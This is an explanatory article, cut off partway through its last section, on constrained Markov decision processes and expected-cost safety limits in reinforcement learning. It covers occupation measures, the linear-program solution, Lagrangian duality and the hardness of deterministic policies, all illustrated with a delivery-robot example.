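# Constrained Markov decision processes and safety constraints as expected cost limits

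## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices under uncertainty. The agent making the choices tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of one or more separate costs below stated limits. Engineers first used the model for queues and communication networks, to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping delays within a limit. It has since become the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error under safety requirements.

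### The model without constraints

A CMDP is built on the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard tool of operations research since the 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, define an MDP by a set of states, the actions available in each state, a probability for every possible next state, and a reward for each action in each state. At each time step, the agent observes the state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and collects the reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

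*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a Markov decision process with an example from chemical processing. The state consists of temperature and concentration readings, and the actions are settings such as a high flow of coolant. If the temperature is medium and the controller chooses high coolant, the temperature might fall to low with probability 90% and, because of some disturbance, stay at medium with probability 10%. An action affects both the immediate reward and which states are likely to follow, so the action with the largest immediate reward can be a bad one.

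A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, and a randomised policy spreads it over several. More general policies may also depend on the time step or the whole history. In a finite MDP without constraints, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, as Kallenberg (2013) notes in *Derman's book as inspiration*. With cost limits, the best policy may have to be randomised.

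A policy and a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states) determine the probability of every possible run, and therefore the expected value of anything that accumulates along a run. Three ways of accumulating reward are common. The finite-horizon criterion adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. The discounted criterion adds up the rewards over an infinite run, but multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The long-run average criterion takes the average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity.

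Reinforcement learning mostly uses the discounted criterion, and here is the version with a normalising factor in front:

$$J_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the expected value when the agent follows $\pi$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only sets the units. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)$ makes them add up to 1, and $J_r(\pi)$ is then an average reward per step in which early steps weigh more than late ones. An agent that earns 10 at every step has $J_r = 10$ whatever the discount factor. Many papers omit $(1-\gamma)$ from their definition of $J$, including *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, the same agent has $J_r = 1{,}000$ when $\gamma = 0.99$, and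 any cost limit must also be 100 times larger to describe the same problem.

### Costs and limits

A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$. A cost function is a signal separate from reward that scores how much each state and action uses up a safety allowance, and each one comes with a cost limit $d_i$. Putting $c_i$ in place of $r$ in the formula above gives the expected cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$, again as an average per step. The problem is then

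$$\text{maximise } J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

A policy that meets every limit is called feasible. The definition does not guarantee that a feasible policy exists, since a designer can set a limit that no policy could meet. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that one exists.

The designer decides what counts as a cost, which can be damage or the use of some resource. *Safety Modulation* (2025) assigns a cost of 1 whenever a safety violation occurs. If all other steps cost 0, the expected cost is the share of steps (with the discounted weights) on which the agent violates the safety requirement, so a limit such as 0.01 is fairly easy to interpret.

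Reward and cost have the same mathematical form, but reward is maximized, while cost only has to stay within its limit $d_i$. Reducing cost below the limit doesn't improve a policy's ranking, so a policy with a cost of exactly $d_i$ ranks above one with a lower cost whenever it earns more reward.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a delivery robot leaves its depot at each step and takes one of two routes. The fast route crosses a crowded yard and has reward 10 and cost 1. The slow route goes around the yard and has reward 4 and cost 0. The robot is always back at the depot when the next step begins, so there is only one state. Its average cost may not exceed 0.25 per step.

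Consider first the policy "always slow". It incurs no cost at any step, so $J_c = 0$, which is within the limit, and its reward is $J_r = 4$. For "always fast" the expected cost is

$$J_c = (1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = 1,$$

four times the limit, so the robot may not use this policy even though its reward is 10. The discount factor drops out, and because each policy does the same thing at every step, the long-run average gives the same two verdicts, as does a finite-horizon total divided by the number of steps. Without the cost limit "always fast" would be the obvious answer. Finding the best policy within the limit is a further problem, and the usual route to it goes through occupation measures, the discounted shares of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair.

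### From queues to safe reinforcement learning

The theory of unconstrained MDPs came first. Feinberg and Shwartz trace it to work in the 1940s and early 1950s on statistics, inventory control and games, and credit a book by Ronald Howard with starting the systematic study of MDPs. For about thirty years, most research concerned dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Classical dynamic programming needs a single objective, so it usually does not apply directly when the goal is to optimise one quantity while keeping others within bounds. Feinberg and Shwartz regard linear and convex programming as more natural tools for such problems.

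Several authors wrote MDPs as linear programs in 1960. Kallenberg traces MDPs with additional constraints to chapter 7, "State-action frequencies and problems with constraints", of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. In *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, Derman and Veinott (1972) then gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often the system visits each state and takes each action there. Earlier methods had worked only if every deterministic policy led the system into a single set of states that it never leaves, a restriction their algorithm removed.

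Much of the motivation for constrained Markov decision processes came from queueing systems, which are the examples in *Estimation and Optimal Control for Constrained Markov Chains* (1986). By then the term was already in use for engineering designs in which performance requirements take the form of constraints. Communication networks made the need for constraints clearer. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that all calls in the old telephone network required the same performance. A network that carries voice, video and data together has to serve applications with different bounds on delay, loss and throughput, and some networks of the 1990s let users contract for guaranteed bounds for the length of a session. The operator of such a network has several objectives, and the contracts' requirements can't be reduced to a single number. For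 example, the operator wants high throughput, but admitting more traffic lengthens the queues.

Eitan Altman published a series of papers on such problems during the 1990s. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) handles systems with countably many states, such as a queue with no maximum length, and treats discounted cost as a special case of total cost. His book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) became the field's standard reference. It considers a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. This is the problem stated above, since minimising a cost and maximising a reward differ only by a minus sign. One chapter works through the control of arrivals and service in a single queue.

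Kushwaha and colleagues credit this book with introducing the CMDP, but constrained problems of this kind were nearly thirty years old by 1999. It is still the book that papers on safe reinforcement learning cite. The field took a while to adopt the CMDP. In 2015, a survey by García and Fernández still listed constraints as one of four families of safety criteria, alongside worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria and a group for everything else. Kushwaha and colleagues now call the CMDP the prevalent formalism, and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), on autonomous driving, presents it as the usual model of safe reinforcement learning.

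This success is partly due to convenience. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. When both use the same discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values, so methods that estimate and improve expected reward also work for cost with almost no change. That is a good reason for a researcher to choose the formulation, but it does not show that an expected total is the right measure of safety in a given application.

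### What the limit promises

In this literature, "safe" has a technical meaning. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), for instance, defines a policy as safe if its expected discounted cost is below a threshold. Safety in this sense is a property of the policy rather than of any particular run, and it depends on the chosen cost function and threshold.

The expectation averages over the policy's own randomness, if it has any, and the environment's randomness, which includes the starting state and every transition after it. If a policy satisfies the limit and the environment behaves exactly as the model assumes, then over a very large number of runs from the start, the mean of the runs' discounted average costs would settle at a number no greater than $d$.

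A limit on expected cost does not bound the cost of any single run. If a policy's runs had average costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1 in equal proportions, their mean would be 0.25 and the policy would satisfy the robot's limit, even though the robot would cross the yard at every step in a quarter of its runs. Averaging can also hide rare but severe outcomes. Discounting gives costs in the distant future very little weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the steps after the first 500 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a robot that switched permanently to the fast route at that point would add less than 0.01 to its expected cost.

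Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from the current state, whatever has happened so far. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that with constraints on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. The limit applies to an average over mutually exclusive futures, so a policy can exceed it in one branch because it stays below it in another. Once the system enters the first branch, the policy continues in a way that would violate the same limit if it were applied afresh from there. Constraints on each realised path do not have this defect.

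Wachi and colleagues set out several stricter limits. A designer can require the total cost to stay within the allowance with probability 1, so that every run complies, or require the same of the cost of each step. For the robot, a per-step limit of 0.25 that must hold with certainty would rule out the fast route. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions an intermediate option, which is to replace the expectation with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

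Whether limiting the average cost is enough depends on what the cost represents. For a fuel bill or network delay, the average is close to what the operator cares about. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot's joints as a counterexample because exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage. Bloor and colleagues consider meeting constraints in expectation typically insufficient for most engineering systems, although they acknowledge that it suits algorithms that learn from samples.

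An expected-cost limit can still bound the probability that an individual run is unsafe, if the limit is tight enough. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. If the expected number of collisions per round of deliveries, without discounting, is at most 0.01, then at most 1% of rounds contain a collision. The robot's limit of 0.25 crossings per step is far too loose for this. After four steps it allows an expected total of one crossing, and from then on the inequality gives no useful bound, because a probability is never more than 1.

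## How is the best policy within a cost limit computed when the environment is known?

If every transition probability, reward and cost is known, solving a linear program gives the best policy of a finite CMDP exactly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints on other weighted sums of them. Here the unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends on each state and action, because the expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ is a weighted sum of these shares. It is not a weighted sum of the action probabilities in $\pi$, because the choice made in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others.

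### Occupation measures

The occupation measure of a policy $\pi$ gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

These shares are never negative and add up to 1. If the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, then $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent's last step is action $a$ in state $s$.

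Expected reward is a sum over time steps of the reward on each pair times the probability of being there. Adding up over time first and over pairs afterwards gives

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c_i(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $\mu_\pi$. Not every table of shares is possible, though, since an agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere. Let $\rho(s')$ be the probability that a run starts in $s'$. Step 0 contributes $(1-\gamma)\rho(s')$ to the time in $s'$. At any later step $t$, the agent is in $s'$ because it was on some pair $(s,a)$ at step $t-1$ and then moved to $s'$, so the later steps contribute

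$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_{t-1}=s,a_{t-1}=a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Adding the two contributions gives one flow equation for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes the finite-horizon version of these equations as conservation of probability flow through the states. Summing the equations over all $s'$ shows that the shares add up to 1, so a separate condition is unnecessary.

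The converse holds too: every non-negative $\mu$ that solves the flow equations is the occupation measure of some policy. That policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

To check this, let $x(s)$ be the denominator, the total time in state $s$. Substituting $\mu(s,a)=x(s)\pi(a\mid s)$ into the flow equations gives one linear equation in $x$ per state, and this system has exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$. The time that $\pi$ spends in each state solves the same system, so it equals $x$, and $\mu$ is therefore the occupation measure of $\pi$. If $x(s)=0$, the formula divides by zero, but the agent never visits that state, so the policy can choose any action there. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses a rule fixed in advance for such states.

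The flow equations also hold for policies that depend on the whole history. For any such policy, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupation measure, and therefore the same reward and costs. So when the limits are on expected cost, using the history brings no gain. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) relies on the same equivalence for a much wider class of state spaces, including continuous ones.

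### The linear program

The CMDP is now the following problem in the unknowns $\mu(s,a)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le d_i \quad\text{for each limit } i,\\
& \sum_a \mu(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s')\quad\text{for each state } s',\\
& \mu(s,a)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

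A solver either returns an optimal $\mu$, which the formula above converts into a policy, or reports that no policy meets the limits. The running time grows polynomially with the number of states, actions and limits.

For the delivery robot, the program can be solved by hand. It has one state and two unknowns, $\mu(\text{fast})$ and $\mu(\text{slow})$. The single flow equation reduces to $\mu(\text{fast})+\mu(\text{slow})=1$. The reward is $10\,\mu(\text{fast})+4\,\mu(\text{slow})$, and the cost limit requires $\mu(\text{fast})\le 0.25$. Taking the fast route more often increases the reward, so the best policy takes it as often as the limit allows, with $\mu(\text{fast})=0.25$ and $\mu(\text{slow})=0.75$. This policy earns $0.25\times 10+0.75\times 4=5.5$ per step, compared with 4 for the policy "always slow".

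The best policy in a CMDP can depend on the starting distribution $\rho$. In an ordinary MDP, one deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution (blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, 2020). A CMDP's cost limit applies to the average over starting states, so if the agent starts more often in a costly part of the system, less of the allowed cost is left for the other starting states.

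*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that linear programming has limited use in practice. The program has one unknown for every state-action pair, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A machine with 20 sensors, each with 10 possible readings, has $10^{20}$ states. The program also needs the transition probabilities as input, which the designer of a learning agent usually does not have. The linear program is still useful for proving facts about optimal policies, even when it can't be solved.

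### How much randomness the optimal policy needs

The robot has one cost limit, and its best policy randomises in one state. This match is an example of a general rule that follows from counting constraints.

If a linear program with $k$ equations in non-negative unknowns has an optimal solution, then it has one in which at most $k$ unknowns are above zero. To apply this to the CMDP, turn each cost limit into an equation by adding an unknown $z_i\ge 0$ for the unused allowance, so that expected cost plus $z_i$ equals $d_i$. With $|S|$ states and $m$ limits there are $|S|+m$ equations, and so at most $|S|+m$ of the shares $\mu(s,a)$ are above zero. If the policy visits every state, it needs at least one action in each, which uses up $|S|$ of them. At most $m$ are left over for second or third choices. (For a state that the policy never visits, the flow equation contains only zeros, and dropping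 it lowers both counts by one.)

So some optimal policy randomises in at most $m$ states. With one limit, it chooses at random between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. With two limits, it may randomise between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state. If the policy stays strictly below a limit, $z_i>0$ counts as one of the positive variables, so only limits that the policy meets exactly can make randomisation necessary. With $m=0$, an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, as expected. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the rule for countably many states, showing that with $M$ limits, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one.

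The agent can also behave optimally by drawing one of at most $m+1$ deterministic policies at the start of a run and following it throughout. The occupation measures that satisfy the flow equations form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and by the count with $m=0$ its corners come from deterministic policies. A cost limit makes a flat cut through this polytope, and the optimum is a corner of what remains. A corner created by one cut lies on an edge of the original polytope, between two of the old corners. With $m$ cuts, the optimum lies on a face of at most $m$ dimensions, and any point of such a face is a weighted average of at most $m+1$ of the original corners. The weights are the probabilities of drawing the corresponding policies.

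This count also holds under other ways of accumulating cost. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) prove it for undiscounted totals in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, where a "cemetery" is a state that the system never leaves. For long-run average cost, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a slightly sharper result for cases where some of the binding limits duplicate others. Only the number $r$ of independent binding limits counts, so $r+1$ deterministic policies are enough. Altman's 1998 paper gives a separate linear program that computes an optimal mixture directly.

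The two forms have the same expected reward and cost, so they are equally good in the CMDP, but their individual runs differ. A robot that picks a route at random before every delivery crosses the yard on about a quarter of its trips in nearly every long run. A robot that picks a route at random once, at the start, crosses on every trip in a quarter of its runs and never in the others. The second robot shows the same uneven pattern as the earlier example, where the limit was met only on average.

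### A price for cost

Another way to solve the problem is to charge the agent for cost instead of forbidding it to exceed the limit. Let $\lambda_i\ge 0$ be the price per unit of cost $c_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian is the reward minus the charge for going over the limits:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

If a policy's expected cost is below the limit $d_i$, $L$ increases by $\lambda_i$ times the difference. For fixed multipliers $\lambda_i$, maximising $L$ over policies is an ordinary MDP with the reward $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$, because the remaining term $\sum_i\lambda_i d_i$ does not depend on the policy. Dynamic programming solves this MDP, and $g(\lambda)$ denotes the maximum of $L$.

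For any multipliers $\lambda\ge 0$, $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best constrained reward. A feasible policy has $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i$, so $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is at least $J_r(\pi)$, and the maximum of $L$ over all policies is at least as large as $L(\pi,\lambda)$. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this bound. It has only one unknown per cost limit, and $g$ is convex for any CMDP because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$.

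At price $\lambda$, the robot's fast route is worth $10-\lambda$ and the slow route is worth 4, so $g(\lambda)=\max(10-\lambda,\,4)+0.25\lambda$.

| Price $\lambda$ | Fast route | Slow route | Better route | Bound $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | fast | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | fast | 7.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | tie | 5.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | slow | 6.25 |

The bound falls by 0.75 per unit of $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 6 and rises by 0.25 per unit above 6. Its minimum, at $\lambda^*=6$, is 5.5, which equals the reward from the linear program.

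The correct Lagrange multiplier does not by itself determine the policy. At a multiplier of 6, the two routes have the same value, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including "always fast", whose cost is four times the limit. Because the multiplier is positive, the expected cost must also equal the limit, so the policy must take the fast route a quarter of the time. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 6 per crossing from the reward would leave the choice of policy open.

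The dual can also be written as a linear program. It has an unknown $v(s)$ for each state, which stands for the total discounted value of starting there when cost has its price:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & (1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho(s)\,v(s)+\sum_i\lambda_i d_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ge r(s,a)-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a,\\
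& \lambda_i\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The dynamic programming inequalities require the value of each state to be at least what any action there yields immediately plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For the robot, they reduce to $(1-\gamma)v\ge 10-\lambda$ and $(1-\gamma)v\ge 4$, and the objective becomes the function in the table.

### Why there is no duality gap

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest dual bound and the best constrained reward. It is zero for the robot and for every finite CMDP with a feasible policy, since the two linear programs are duals of each other and linear programs have no gap. This is the classical result in Altman's 1999 book. His 1998 paper shows that, under further conditions, the two programs also have no gap for total cost with countably many states.

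In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved a version for reinforcement learning, where states and actions may be continuous. Their theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that Slater's condition holds. This condition requires some policy to keep every cost strictly below its limit. The robot example satisfies it because "always slow" has cost 0 and the limit is 0.25.

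The theorem is surprising at first sight because the problem is not convex in the policy. In a convex problem, the average of two feasible solutions is feasible. In another invented example, a robot reaches a junction, and turning right there leads to a second junction. Turning right at both leads it into a hazard with cost 1. If it turns right with probability $p$ at the first junction and $q$ at the second, its expected cost (ignoring discounting) is $pq$. Let the limit be 0.2. The policies $p=1,\,q=0.2$ and $p=0.2,\,q=1$ both meet it exactly, but averaging their action probabilities gives $p=q=0.6$ and an expected cost of 0.36, which is over the limit.

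Averaging the occupation measures works, unlike averaging the probabilities. Under the first policy, the robot always reaches the second junction and turns right there in 20% of runs. Under the second, it reaches that junction in only 20% of runs and always turns right there. On average it reaches the junction in 60% of runs and turns right in 20%, so the recovered policy has $p=0.6$, $q=0.2/0.6=1/3$ and a cost of 0.2. The formula for $\pi(a\mid s)$ weights each policy in proportion to how often it visits the state, whereas a plain average of probabilities weights the policies equally.

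This kind of averaging is enough to close the gap, and the argument of Paternain and colleagues is short. In the case of a single limit, let $V(d)$ be the best reward when the limit is $d$. Take two limits $d_1$ and $d_2$ and average the occupation measures of their best policies. The resulting policy meets the limit halfway between $d_1$ and $d_2$ and earns the average of the two rewards, so $V$ at the halfway point is at least that average. The same holds for any other weights. The curve $V$ is therefore concave, which means that it bends downwards or runs straight, and a straight line touching it at $d$ stays on or above it everywhere. Call the slope of the line $\lambda^*$. Any policy $\pi$ earns at most $V(J_c(\pi))$, by the definition of $V$, so

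$$J_r(\pi)\le V\big(J_c(\pi)\big)\le V(d)+\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*)\le V(d)$ for every policy. The dual bound at $\lambda^*$ is therefore at most the best constrained reward. It can never be lower, so the two are equal.

By the same argument, the multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward increases as the cost limit is raised. For the robot, $V(d)=4+6d$ for limits between 0 and 1, so the multiplier is 6, and raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 adds 0.06 to the reward. Above $d=1$, $V(d)$ stays at 10, so raising the limit further adds no reward.

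Slater's condition guarantees a supporting line that is not vertical, so a finite optimal multiplier exists. If the robot's limit were 0, no policy would stay strictly below it, and the condition would fail. The dual bound would be $\max(10-\lambda,\,4)$, which equals 4 for every $\lambda \ge 6$. The gap would still be zero, but the set of optimal multipliers would have no upper bound. With infinitely many states or actions, the slope at the smallest feasible limit can be infinite, and then no finite multiplier is optimal.

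The theorem covers all policies, while a learning system searches only those that its neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues assume that the network can approximate the action probabilities of any policy in every state to within a total error of $\epsilon$, and show that the occupation measure is then off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\epsilon$ when $\gamma=0.99$. A sufficiently expressive network can therefore make the loss arbitrarily small. Evaluating $g(\lambda)$ still requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each $\lambda$, which Paternain and colleagues acknowledge is intractable for general classes of policies. The theorem concerns which policies exist and does not guarantee that training will find the solution.

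All of this also assumes a single known transition model. If the limits must hold for a set of possible models, strong duality can fail, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is then NP-hard.

### How large the multiplier can be

A known policy that keeps a margin below the limits gives an upper bound on the optimal multipliers. Suppose a policy $\hat\pi$ has $J_{c_i}(\hat\pi)\le d_i-\xi$ for every limit, with a margin $\xi>0$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best constrained policy. Because there is no gap, $J_r(\pi^*)$ equals $g(\lambda^*)$, the maximum of the Lagrangian at the optimal prices, and that is at least the Lagrangian's value at $\hat\pi$:

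$$J_r(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J_r(\hat\pi)+\sum_i\lambda_i^*\big(d_i-J_{c_i}(\hat\pi)\big)\;\ge\;J_r(\hat\pi)+\xi\sum_i\lambda_i^*.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^*\;\le\;\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)}{\xi},$$

the reward lost by playing safe, divided by the margin that playing safe buys.

With "always slow" as $\hat\pi$, the robot's bound is $(5.5-4)/0.25=6$. This equals $\lambda^*$ because "always slow" is one of the policies that maximise the Lagrangian when the multiplier is 6. A worse safe policy gives a looser bound. If the robot could also stay in its depot, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the bound from that policy would be $5.5/0.25=22$. A designer who doesn't know the optimal reward can use the largest possible reward instead. For "always slow" this gives $(10-4)/0.25=24$, which an algorithm searching for the multiplier can still use as an upper limit. The bound goes to infinity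 as the margin shrinks to 0, which matches the case of a cost limit of 0. Omitting the normalising factor $(1-\gamma)$ changes neither the multiplier nor these bounds, because it multiplies the reward gap and the margin by the same number.

### Why deterministic policies are harder

Designers sometimes want a policy without randomness. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and easier to implement.

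For the robot, the restriction costs reward. Of the two deterministic policies that look only at the current state, "always fast" breaks the limit and "always slow" earns 4. The dual bound stays at 5.5, because at any fixed price some deterministic policy already maximises the Lagrangian. A duality gap of 1.5 opens up, and no choice of price closes it. (A timetable can do better than either policy. Crossing the yard on every fourth trip gives a long-run average cost of exactly 0.25, but the robot then has to keep count.)

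Requiring a deterministic policy also makes computation harder. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. His proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip can visit every town on a map exactly once.

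A fast method for finding the best deterministic policy would also quickly find a tour that visits every town on a map once and returns to the start, if one exists. Suppose the agent starts in town 1 of a map with $n$ towns and travels along the roads, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 whenever it is in town 1. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so the agent either returns to town 1 every $k$ steps or never returns. Its discounted share of time there is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^k)$ if it returns and $1-\gamma$ if it does not. The cost limit is set to $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^n)$, the share for a tour of all $n$ towns. With five towns and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is about 0.244. A loop of four towns has a share of about 0.291, which exceeds the limit, and a route that never returns has a share of only 0.1. The best deterministic policy therefore reaches a reward of 0.244 if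 and only if a complete tour exists. A randomised policy can reach the same share without a complete tour by sometimes returning early and sometimes not returning, so the linear program, which allows randomised policies, does not help find a tour.

The difficulty remains even if the agent moves through the states in a fixed order. In the knapsack problem, someone chooses items of the greatest total value under a weight limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) turns this into a chain of states with one item at each, which the agent takes or skips before moving on. The paper's proof concerns a limit on the probability of exceeding a total, but this is equivalent to a limit on expected cost under a deterministic policy, because nothing in the chain is random. Suppose the weight limit is 10 and there are three items, one of weight 6 and value 12,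 and two of weight 5 and value 9 each. The best deterministic choice is the two lighter items, worth 18. The best randomised policy always takes the heavy item and takes one of the others with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 19.2 and an expected weight of exactly 10. This policy is easy to calculate by taking items in order of value per unit of weight until the limit is reached, but it gets its higher value by exceeding the limit in 80% of runs, with a weight of 11.

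Randomisation no longer helps when the limit must hold with certainty. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that the accumulated cost may not exceed at any point in any run. They show that some deterministic policy that tracks the cost so far is then optimal, but that finding it is NP-hard because the problem contains the knapsack problem. The linear program avoids these combinatorial choices because an expected-cost limit averages the cost over runs.

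Deterministic policies become tractable again if an approximately optimal one is good enough. McMahan's 2024 paper covers one cost limit over a finite horizon of $H$ steps and allows the policy to depend on the history. Ordinary dynamic programming fails in this setting because the cost a decision may incur depends on the costs of decisions in other possible futures. McMahan's algorithm instead minimises cost subject to a demand for reward. In each state the agent has a demand $v$ and chooses an action and a new demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, such that the immediate reward plus the expected new demand is at least $v$. Choosing these demands is itself a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by rounding the demands. Since the rounding affects only reward, the policy still satisfies the cost limit, and its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best that any deterministic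 policy can earn.

The running time is proportional to $H^7|S|^5|A|\,r_{\max}^3/\epsilon^3$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. This is polynomial as long as $r_{\max}$ is not extremely large, and the result settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives $2\times10^{15}$, so the guarantee is not yet practical. McMahan notes a variant with a quadratically better running time.

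Computing a policy is harder with several cost limits. With one limit, dynamic programming can find the deterministic policy with the lowest cost and so decide whether any is feasible, but with two, finding any feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore relaxes the limits instead of the reward. The algorithm assigns a budget of expected future cost to each possible next state and rounds the budgets. It returns a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best feasible deterministic policy and exceeds each limit by at most $\epsilon$. In a test on knapsack problems, its solutions nearly always stayed within the original budget. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of limits $m$, but it includes the factors $H^{6m+1}$ and $|S|^{4m+2}$, which are $H^{13}$ and $|S|^{10}$ for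 two limits. McMahan also proves that some such dependence on $m$ is unavoidable, because even finding a policy that exceeds the limits by at most $\epsilon$ is NP-hard if the number of limits grows with the size of the problem.

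## Why set a limit on cost instead of subtracting a penalty from reward?

The usual alternative to a cost limit is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight $w$, replaces the reward $r$ with $r-wc$, and trains the agent on an ordinary MDP. The duality gap is zero, so with the right $w$ the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best constrained reward. A designer who knew that $w$ might therefore seem not to need a constraint.

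The delivery robot is a counterexample. The designer wants it to take the fast route on a quarter of trips, but no penalty makes that the only best policy. If $x$ is the share of fast trips and $w$ is the penalty per crossing, the penalised reward is $4+(6-w)x$. This is a straight line in $x$, so the best policy is "always fast" when $w<6$ and "always slow" when $w>6$, and every policy ties when $w=6$.

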